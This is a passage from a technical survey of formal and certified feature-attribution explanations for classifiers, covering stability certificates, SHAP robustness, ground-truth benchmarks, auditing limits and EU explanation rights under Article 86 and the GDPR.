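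A list of features can't express a trade-off between them. The linear score approves an applicant exactly when 2a + b > 3, but the abductive explanation {a, b} guarantees approval only for applicants with exactly a = 1.2 and b = 0.8. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2024) widens each exact value to a range, which shows whether a nearby value would give the same result. In the example, "a is at least 1.2 and b is above 0.6" is valid, and so is "a is above 1.1 and b is at least 0.8". Neither pair of ranges contains the other, and neither shows that a higher a can make up for a lower b.

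Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow an explanation to be any formula whose solutions all have the same label, including one that relates several features. They start with a formula that fixes every feature at its current value. A second formula describes the network and requires a different label. The two formulas contradict each other, and the solver extracts a third formula, called a Craig interpolant, from the proof of this contradiction. The original input satisfies the interpolant, usually along with many other inputs. The interpolant still contradicts the second formula, so every input that satisfies it has the original input's label.

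They compared this with other formal explanations on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The method in the second row starts with an abductive explanation and widens its values to ranges.

| Explanation | Features no longer held at one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
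| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The space explanation is the fastest to compute and lets every feature vary somewhat, but few people could make sense of 51 inequalities. Removing all the redundant inequalities left between four and six on average and took 8 to 17 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, the formulas had 209 inequalities and took about 10 seconds each to compute. Attempts to simplify them for 50 images exceeded the two-hour limit.

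These counts equal the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1 for heart attacks and 200 + 9 for digits). The third network in the study has 40 hidden units and six rival classes, and its formulas have about 46 inequalities. This suggests that a typical formula describes something close to the linear region of the ReLU network that contains the input, cut off where the label changes. If so, the explanation follows the boundary exactly within that region, but may not reach a part of the boundary that is closer to the input but lies in the next region. The results also depend on the interpolation algorithm. The most conservative one returned only the original input, and the most permissive one produced formulas with an average of 67,331 inequalities for digits.

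### Long explanations and impossible inputs

People can read an explanation of a hundred or more pixels only as a picture, and even seven conditions may be too many for tabular data. One way to shorten explanations is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports an average length of 6.8 features for a naive Bayes classifier on census data with 13 features. The average fell to 3.0 with a required probability of 90% and a target of at most four features. With the shorter explanation, however, the next input that meets the same conditions may be classified differently.

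Explanations are often long because they have to cover combinations of values that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey acknowledge this weakness, which also affects formal feature attribution. Suppose every loan applicant with a permanent job also has savings, so that b = 1 implies c = 1. If the solver is given this constraint, the abductive explanation for the applicant (0, 1, 1) shrinks from {b, c} to {b}. The contrastive explanation {c} disappears, because no applicant can have the job without the savings.

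Someone who knows the population has to supply such rules, and the guarantee holds only for inputs that obey them. If someone with a job and no savings later applies to the lender, the explanation {b} implies approval, but the classifier will refuse it. The unrestricted explanation {b, c} is longer but remains correct even for unusual applicants like this one. Limiting the radius excludes remote inputs without requiring knowledge of the population, but some nearby inputs may still be impossible. In an image, for example, the solver may change every free pixel independently, in patterns that no camera would produce. Such a counterfactual proves that the boundary is close, but not that the classifier will ever receive an input on the other side.

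## Certificates that an attribution is stable

A *certificate* is a statement, proved or statistically bounded, about how a prediction or an explanation behaves under specified changes. Solver-based certificates require the classifier to be written as equations, and so far they work only for fairly small networks. Other certificates require only the ability to run the classifier on altered inputs.

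Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, turn an attribution into a selection by keeping the features with the highest attributions, often the top 25%, and setting the rest to zero. They call the selection stable if the classifier gives it the same label as the whole input, and still gives that label when any of the zeroed features are restored. Stability usually means instead that the attribution itself changes little when the input does.

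Popular methods often fail this test. In one example, a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches, labelled a photograph "goldfish" with 98.7% probability. When it saw only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, the probability was still 95.9%, but restoring one more patch changed the label to "axolotl".

This requirement is weaker than the one for an abductive explanation, which must hold whatever values the other features take. Here, each of the other features either keeps its present value or is blank. For example, suppose the score is 2a + b − 3, the input is (1.2, 0.8), and a blank feature is set to its mean of 1. Showing only a gives a score of 0.4, and restoring b gives 0.2, so a alone passes, even though the only abductive explanation is {a, b}. The result depends on the blank value. If it is 0 instead, showing only a gives −0.6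 and the selection fails.

Checking every addition is usually impossible. If an image has 64 patches and the selection contains 16, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, subsets of the other 48 that could be added. Xue and colleagues therefore guarantee stability only for additions of up to r features, where r is the *radius*. Later work calls this guarantee *hard stability*. They also certify that hiding up to r unselected features of the full input leaves its label unchanged.

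### Multiplicative smoothing

The goldfish label changed despite its 96% probability because nothing limited how much one patch could change the output. Multiplicative smoothing imposes a limit by replacing the classifier's output with the average of its class probabilities over many randomly masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps each feature with probability λ and blanks the others.

Suppose that two selections differ in k features. For any one mask, the classifier can see a difference only if at least one of those k features survives, which has a probability of at most λk. Its output for a class then changes by at most 1, and otherwise it doesn't change at all. The average therefore changes by at most λk. In the worst case, the probability of the top class falls by λk and that of the runner-up rises by λk, so the label is safe up to a radius of

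r = (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged probabilities for the selection. The table rounds the radius down to whole features.

| Gap between the top two classes | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1/4 | λ = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selection whose score is close to the threshold therefore gets a small radius or none, even if the selection is stable. For example, a classifier that gives two classes probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for every mask never changes its label, but the formula gives a radius of only 0.16 even at λ = 1/8.

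Because the proof doesn't require features to drop out independently, Xue and colleagues can use a small set of masks, typically 64, in which each feature is visible in exactly a fraction λ of the masks. At λ = 1/4, that is 16 of the 64. Running the classifier once with each mask gives the exact average, so the certificate has no sampling error. The more common kind of smoothing, which adds random noise, would not work here because noise in the mask can let traces of hidden features through.

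### Small radii and lost accuracy

The certified radii are small in practice. Xue and colleagues tested the Vision Transformer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, selecting the quarter of patches that SHAP ranked highest in each. According to a post on the DebugML blog, at λ = 1/8 about 20% of the selections kept the original label and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so a radius of 1% covers one patch at most. At this λ, no selection can have a radius above four patches.

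The true radii may be much larger than the certified ones. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the label, they often found none, even among additions covering up to half of the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such addition exists, but it suggests that the certificates are very conservative.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate because it sees mostly blank inputs. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the accuracy of the Vision Transformer on ImageNet and of RoBERTa, a language model, on tweets expressing one of four emotions:

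| Share of features kept, λ | Largest possible radius | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

A guarantee covering two added words thus reduces RoBERTa's accuracy by more than half. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, perhaps because they first trained their classifiers further on masked inputs, but they also found a pronounced drop for ResNet50, an older type of image classifier. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, so they don't cover the original if a developer deploys that instead.

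### Soft stability

In the published version of the paper, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) replace the requirement that every addition preserve the label with a *stability rate*, τᵣ. This is the probability that the label stays the same after adding a set of hidden features drawn at random from all sets of up to r such features. Hard stability is the special case where the rate is 1.

Estimating the rate takes only repeated runs of the unmodified classifier. One draws N random additions and counts the share that leave the label unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, this share is within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

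N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, both ε and δ are 0.1. The numerator is ln 20, about 3.00, and the denominator is 0.02, so N must be at least 149.8, which rounds up to 150 samples. An error of 0.01 would require about 15,000. This sample size doesn't depend on the classifier or the number of features. In an example from the draft, the label stayed the same in 96.7% of 150 samples when up to four patches were added to a SHAP selection, so the true rate is at least 86.7% with 90% confidence.

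Unlike multiplicative smoothing, this method does not penalize a score for being close to the threshold. The classifier that always gives 0.52 and 0.48 has a stability rate of 1, and 150 samples are enough to certify that the rate is at least 0.9. Borderline selections get low rates only if adding features changes their labels.

However, the rate can hide rare failures. Jin and colleagues divided images into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves 10,879 ways to add at most two of the other 147. If only one of these changes the label, 150 random samples have a 1.4% chance of including it. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate of hard stability that needs only 22 samples for the same error and confidence, if the label stays the same in all of them. But this shows only that at most 10% of additions change the label, which falls well short of hard stability as they define it. They acknowledge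 that statistical certificates may be insufficient where the stakes are high or someone is deliberately looking for a failure.

The phrase "up to r" is also misleading, because there are far more large sets than small ones. With 147 hidden patches and r = 5, about 97% of the sampled additions contain exactly five patches, so a high rate at r = 5 is almost no evidence about the effect of adding a single patch. At r = 100, the typical addition contains about 74 patches, and the rate is practically the same as for r = 147. Estimating a separate rate for each size and reporting the lowest, an alternative that Jin and colleagues mention, avoids this problem.

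They compared attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets, always selecting the top 25% of features:

- On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates. Integrated gradients and MFABA, another gradient-based method, had lower rates but did better than random selections.
- On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart.
- Certificates from multiplicative smoothing hardly distinguished the methods on any model.

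Part of LIME and SHAP's advantage on images may come from the test, which hides parts of the input as both methods do. Averages also conceal large differences between individual explanations. In one DebugML example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches of an image, yet at r = 2 the stability rate was 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's.

Jin and colleagues still find mild smoothing useful, with λ of 0.5 or more. It raised stability rates in most of their tests, especially for the ResNet classifiers. They explain this with a bound that depends on the distance γ between the score and the threshold. If random additions move the score by at most Q on average, at most a share Q/γ of them can move it by more than γ, so the stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ. For Q = 0.05, this guarantees a rate of at least 0.75 when γ is 0.2 but nothing when γ is 0.05. Smoothing improves the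 bound to 1 − λQ/γ. However, the theorem uses the same γ before and after smoothing, although smoothing can bring the score closer to the threshold.

### How far SHAP scores can move

The certificates so far concern the label. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, instead limit how much the attribution itself can change, which is stability in the usual sense. Their results cover methods that remove features and record the effect on the score, including SHAP. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for exact interventional SHAP scores of d features

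‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

Gradients have no such guarantee unless the curvature is also limited. The wavy score b − 0.1 sin(20a) has the same maximum slope, √5, as the linear score 2a + b − 3, so the same bound applies to both, about 6.3 per unit of distance. The inputs (0, 0.02) and (0.079, 0.12) are 0.127 apart, so their SHAP scores can differ by at most 0.81. They actually differ by 0.14, while the gradients differ by 2. However, no continuous attribution can point to recourse for every classifier.

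The observational version of SHAP, which averages over people who share the fixed values, has a weaker guarantee. Knowing one feature's value can sharply change which values are likely for the others, so L is replaced by L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute score and M measures how fast those likelihoods change. If two features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and scores lie between 0 and 1, Lin and colleagues' formula adds 3.1 to L at a correlation of 0.9 and 10 at 0.99.

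The observational version is more robust to changes in the model. Lin and colleagues prove that the SHAP scores of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the models' outputs. That largest difference is taken over all inputs for the interventional version, but only over realistic inputs for the observational version. In the earlier example where b always equals a, a second model that returns b instead of a gives the same output on every input that can occur. At (1, 1), the observational scores stay at (1/4, 1/4), but the interventional scores change from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2).

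Neither bound depends on the decision boundary. If a compressed copy of an image classifier never differs from the original by more than 0.001 in any class probability, the two models' interventional SHAP scores for 196 patches are at most 0.028 apart in Euclidean distance. The models can therefore label a borderline image differently and still have nearly identical attributions for it.

Lin and colleagues concede that their bounds are often far too cautious, and L is hard to compute for realistic networks. Their experiments with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so tends to limit the slope, may be more useful in practice. Shapley values changed less under the same noise when they trained networks this way.

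Other certificates address narrower questions. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats an attribution map as a classification of each pixel and certifies that individual pixels keep their class under small changes to the image. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends smoothing certificates to circuits, the subnetworks used to explain a model's behaviour. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) tests whether the top features in a SHAP or LIME ranking would stay on top if the software drew more samples.

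### Stable selections that explain little

None of these certificates establishes that the classifier relied on the highlighted features. The lender described earlier approves anyone with a guarantor, or with both a permanent job and savings. An applicant with none of these has the input (0, 0, 0). If 0 is also the blank value, hiding features changes nothing, so every selection, even an empty one, has a stability rate of 1 and the largest radius that multiplicative smoothing can give. Yet this applicant is as close to the boundary as possible, because finding a guarantor would reverse the refusal. The certificates cover only what happens when hidden features are restored to the applicant's own values, so they don't address recourse, which requires changing those values.

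A selection can also pass while leaving out something important. Suppose a classifier labels an image "horse" whenever the image contains either a horse or a certain photographer's watermark. For a watermarked photograph of a horse, a selection that shows only the animal is stable, because restoring the watermark doesn't change the label. Someone who relied on the certificate wouldn't learn that the watermark alone is enough to produce the label.

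A stable selection can also include irrelevant features. If a selection is stable under all additions, it remains so after irrelevant features are added, and Xue and colleagues point out that selecting the whole input is always stable.

Lin and colleagues separately tested whether attributions depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the attributions before and after. On wine-quality data, attributions from removal-based methods diverged from the originals faster than those from integrated gradients. This is evidence that removal-based attributions depend on what the network has learned, but an attribution can respond to the network's parameters and still highlight the wrong features.

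## Tests, audits and legal requirements

Judging whether an attribution highlights the wrong features requires a definition of the right ones. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods lack such a definition. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never specified which features LIME should highlight, so none of its outputs can be called wrong. Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what a particular group of users needs to know and turn that into a formal problem before they design a method to solve it. Developers should then test the method on data with known answers, and check its robustness last.

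### A definition that popular methods fail

Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property* as a minimum requirement. If a method gives a feature non-zero importance, that feature must have a statistical association with the outcome the classifier learned to predict.

In one of their examples, the first feature is x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the outcome and x₂ is unrelated to it. For instance, x₁ might be blood pressure and x₂ age, if a disease affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. A classifier with the score x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly because x₂ cancels the unwanted part of x₁, even though x₂ alone contains no information about y. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor variable*.

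Suppose y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₂ averages 0. A patient with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2 has a score of 1. The gradient is (1, 1), and SHAP gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, so x₂ gets the larger attribution even though it is unrelated to the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem and finds that most of the methods studied give the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals among the methods that do. Common faithfulness tests miss this because removing x₂ makes the classifier less accurate, so a method that highlights x₂ looks faithful.

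Whether these attributions are errors depends on what the user wants to know. If x₁ stays at −1, lowering x₂ from 2 to below 1 flips the label, so x₂ matters as much to the decision boundary as x₁ does. Pattern, a method that has the property in this example, measures how each feature varies with the classifier's output across the data, and it gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Those scores are right for a researcher looking for signs of the disease, but they would mislead a patient whose recorded age is wrong, since correcting it could reverse the diagnosis.

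The property is also trivial to satisfy, because a method that gives every feature a score of zero never violates it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

### Images with known informative pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) turned this idea into a benchmark in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, produced 40,000 images per task, and trained up to three types of classifier on each. Attributions counted as correct if they fell on the blocks. Most of the 16 methods did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which makes some of those pixels suppressors. On two of the three non-linear tasks with correlated backgrounds, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all of the methods.

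In one of these two tasks, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether their brightness matches (both bright or both dark). A single pixel is equally likely to be bright or dark in either class, so by itself it has no association with the class. Under a literal reading of the statistical association property, every non-zero attribution on this task would be a false positive. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that determine the class by construction.

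*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the group's first benchmark, acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between domains.

### Visible watermarks and learned watermarks

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether attributions reveal what an image classifier has learned. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed place, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, and in the third, no photographs did.

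Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar images, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. For networks trained on the second set, the figure was 89% on both kinds of images. An attribution method that reveals what a classifier has learned should therefore treat the watermark differently in the two groups of networks.

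The five methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was visible and about the average when it was not, almost regardless of which set the network had learned from. The table shows how much of the variation in this relative importance each factor explained across the first two groups of networks. The two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the score back through the network by different rules.

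| Method | Watermark visible in the test image | Watermark a clue during training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

Attributions gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had not been trained on watermarked images. The researchers conclude that attributions mainly follow visually salient features, such as brightness and sharp edges, and depend little on what the model learned.

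They then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy barely changed, but the watermark now lowered the area's importance under gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and under integrated gradients in two of the three settings.

For integrated gradients, the baseline can explain the reversal. Suppose the baseline is 0, a pixel has the value 0.2, and the score rises by 0.5 per unit. The pixel's attribution is 0.1, and a watermark that brightens the pixel to 0.6 raises the attribution to 0.3. In the reversed encoding, the slope is −0.5 and the watermark lowers the pixel's value from 0.8 to 0.4, so the attribution changes from −0.4 to −0.2. The same watermark triples the attribution's size in one encoding and halves it in the other, because a baseline of 0 means black in the first and white in the second. The label and the position of the boundary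 are the same in both encodings.

Networks trained on images without watermarks ranked dogs above cats 90% of the time on clean images and 87% when half the images had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their scores and deserved some attribution, so the claim that attributions are largely independent of the model is somewhat overstated. But the experiment shows that a watermark in an attribution map is very weak evidence that the classifier learned to use it as a clue. *Feature salience* covers one network architecture and the attribution methods' default settings.

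### A benchmark for tabular data

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on tabular data. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient to keep the directions that are prominent across the training data. Three artificial tasks had 20 features, of which only five or six determined the class, and Katakam derived the correct attributions from the functions that generated the data. The correct attributions for the two real datasets are unknown, so Katakam set the features with the highest average attributions to their means, retrained the network and measured the remaining accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct attributions for the artificial tasks (higher is better) and a summary of the remaining accuracy for the real data (lower is better).

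| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Adult income | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

No method does best on every task. AGOP-IxG has the highest correlation on all three artificial tasks but the lowest on the income data, where the differences between methods are tiny. LIME nearly matches AGOP-IxG on the linear task but does worst on the other two artificial tasks.

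The attributions counted as correct describe the function used to generate the data, not the trained network. On the two non-linear tasks, the network fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, so it may have relied on irrelevant features. If it did, a method that accurately showed this would score lower.

None of these three benchmarks varies the distance to the boundary, and two of them leave out many of the inputs closest to it. *XAI-TRIS* and Katakam's artificial tasks include only correctly classified inputs. Katakam added noise to the class scores before assigning labels, which changes the label mainly where the two highest scores are almost tied. Excluding the 8% to 16% of test inputs that were misclassified therefore disproportionately removes borderline cases. The network's average confidence in its correct predictions was 99%. An attribution method could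 do well on these tests and still fail for an applicant who has just missed a threshold.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey take a different approach. In July 2026 they proposed that anyone who publishes attributions should report ten things:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature
3. the baseline
4. how the method removes or perturbs features
5. the path or sampling design
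6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies
7. approximation error and random seeds
8. whether the attribution changes when someone randomizes the model or its training labels
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failure modes

They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

Several items would help a reader notice a problem near a boundary. The baseline shows that a SHAP score compares an applicant with an average, not with the threshold. The sampling distribution shows whether LIME's samples could have reached a threshold three standard deviations away. The list of properties shows whether the method is complete and linear, in which case the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies.

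But the reader also needs to know the threshold, and no item requires it. One of Sarpong and Commey's model reports, for a credit-risk classifier, gives the output (the probability of default), the 14 features, the 1,000 reference cases and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, but not the threshold or the decision. It also lacks a measure of stability, although item 9 requires one.

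The faithfulness measure in that report is *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the change in score that the attribution predicts and the actual change when the input is changed slightly at random. For the earlier linear score 2a + b − 3, with both means at 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, the gradient has an infidelity of 0. The exact SHAP scores have an infidelity of 0.04 for both the applicant at (1.2, 0.8) and the one at (3, 2), which means a typical error of 0.2. That error is as large as the first applicant's entire score but small compared with the second's score of 5. Infidelity can therefore warn of a boundary problem only if the report also states how far the score is from the threshold.

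### How much data an audit needs

Even a full report is of limited use if nobody can check it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who has no access to the classifier, such as an organization that pools the explanations given to many job applicants. The auditor sees the labels and explanations for a random set of inputs, but cannot choose the inputs.

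Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that should match the real one in that region. For Anchors, the region is a box and the simple classifier always gives the same label. For gradients and LIME, they assume a ball and a linear classifier. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because it is unclear what region a SHAP score describes, so this kind of audit can't refute a SHAP score.

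An explanation's error is the share of inputs in its region that the simple classifier labels wrongly. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have an error above some limit, which requires other inputs from the same regions. If a region contains one in a million inputs, the auditor needs about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance that at least one falls in it. The auditor needs 100 million to get an average of 100 in the region, which is enough to estimate the error to within about 10 percentage points.

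Combining rough estimates from many regions might seem to avoid this, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it can't help much. For every auditor, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of inputs is no more than

1/(2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

Here λ is the share of inputs in the smallest region, and ε is the tolerated error of the estimate, which must be below 1/48. With ε = 0.01 and λ of one in a billion, an audit needs more than about 73,500 inputs, and possibly far more. The paper also describes an auditing method that succeeds with a number of inputs roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

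Where the boundary is irregular, explanations have to cover small regions, and an auditor needs more random inputs to test them. Suppose the classifier with the wavy boundary b = 0.1 sin(20a) receives inputs spread evenly over a from 0 to 1 and b from −0.5 to 0.5. An explanation that says every input with b above 0.1 gets the positive label covers 40% of inputs, so the auditor needs 250 random inputs to get about 100 in its region. Where the wave is steepest, a linear explanation of the boundary is about 99% accurate within a radius of 0.1. That region covers only 3% of inputs, so the auditor needs about 3,200 to get the same 100. If the waves were half as high and half as wide, the radius would also have to be halved, and the auditor would need about 12,700. With ten features, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 1,024.

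Closeness to the boundary doesn't cause this difficulty by itself. If the boundary is straight, one linear explanation can cover all inputs, including those beside the boundary. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an extreme example of a curved boundary, with data on three concentric spheres and a different label on the middle one. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share of the data is less than one input in a billion.

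They conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations, and that only a third party with more access to the model might be able to. If that party could run the classifier on realistic inputs inside a region, about 100 would be as effective as 100 million random ones. Passing the audit would not make an explanation trustworthy, because the explanation could match the classifier and still mislead in some other way.

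### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, limits the right to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

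It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the obligations in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the official text shows no change to it, so its original date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, appears to still apply. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organization could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, which would leave the right without effect until December 2027.

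The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

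Neither Article 86 nor the judgment prescribes a method or a test of accuracy, so people disagree about whether feature attributions are enough. Günther and colleagues (2025) extend their doubts about local methods to Article 86, arguing that a person should be able, at least in principle, to verify or contest an explanation. The European consumer organization BEUC also argues, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

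One argument for attributions is that the law requires the main elements of a decision, not a complete description of the classifier, and a short list of features is a natural way to provide them. An explanation can also be useful without being informative in Günther and colleagues' strict sense. These arguments are reasonable if the organization also explains what comparison the attribution values represent.

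However, even a correct list can leave out what the person needs when a refusal is borderline. An applicant at (1, 0.8) has a score of −0.2 under 2a + b − 3. With both means at 1, the SHAP scores are 0 for a and −0.2 for b, so only b seems to have counted against the application. Yet the smallest single-feature change that would reverse the refusal is raising a to just above 1.1. If the lender had recorded a as 1 when it was really 1.2, correcting the mistake would lead to approval, but the SHAP scores give the applicant no reason to check that entry. A statement that the lender would have approved the application with a above 1.1 is the kind of information the court suggested, and an auditor with access to the classifier could test that statement with a few queries.
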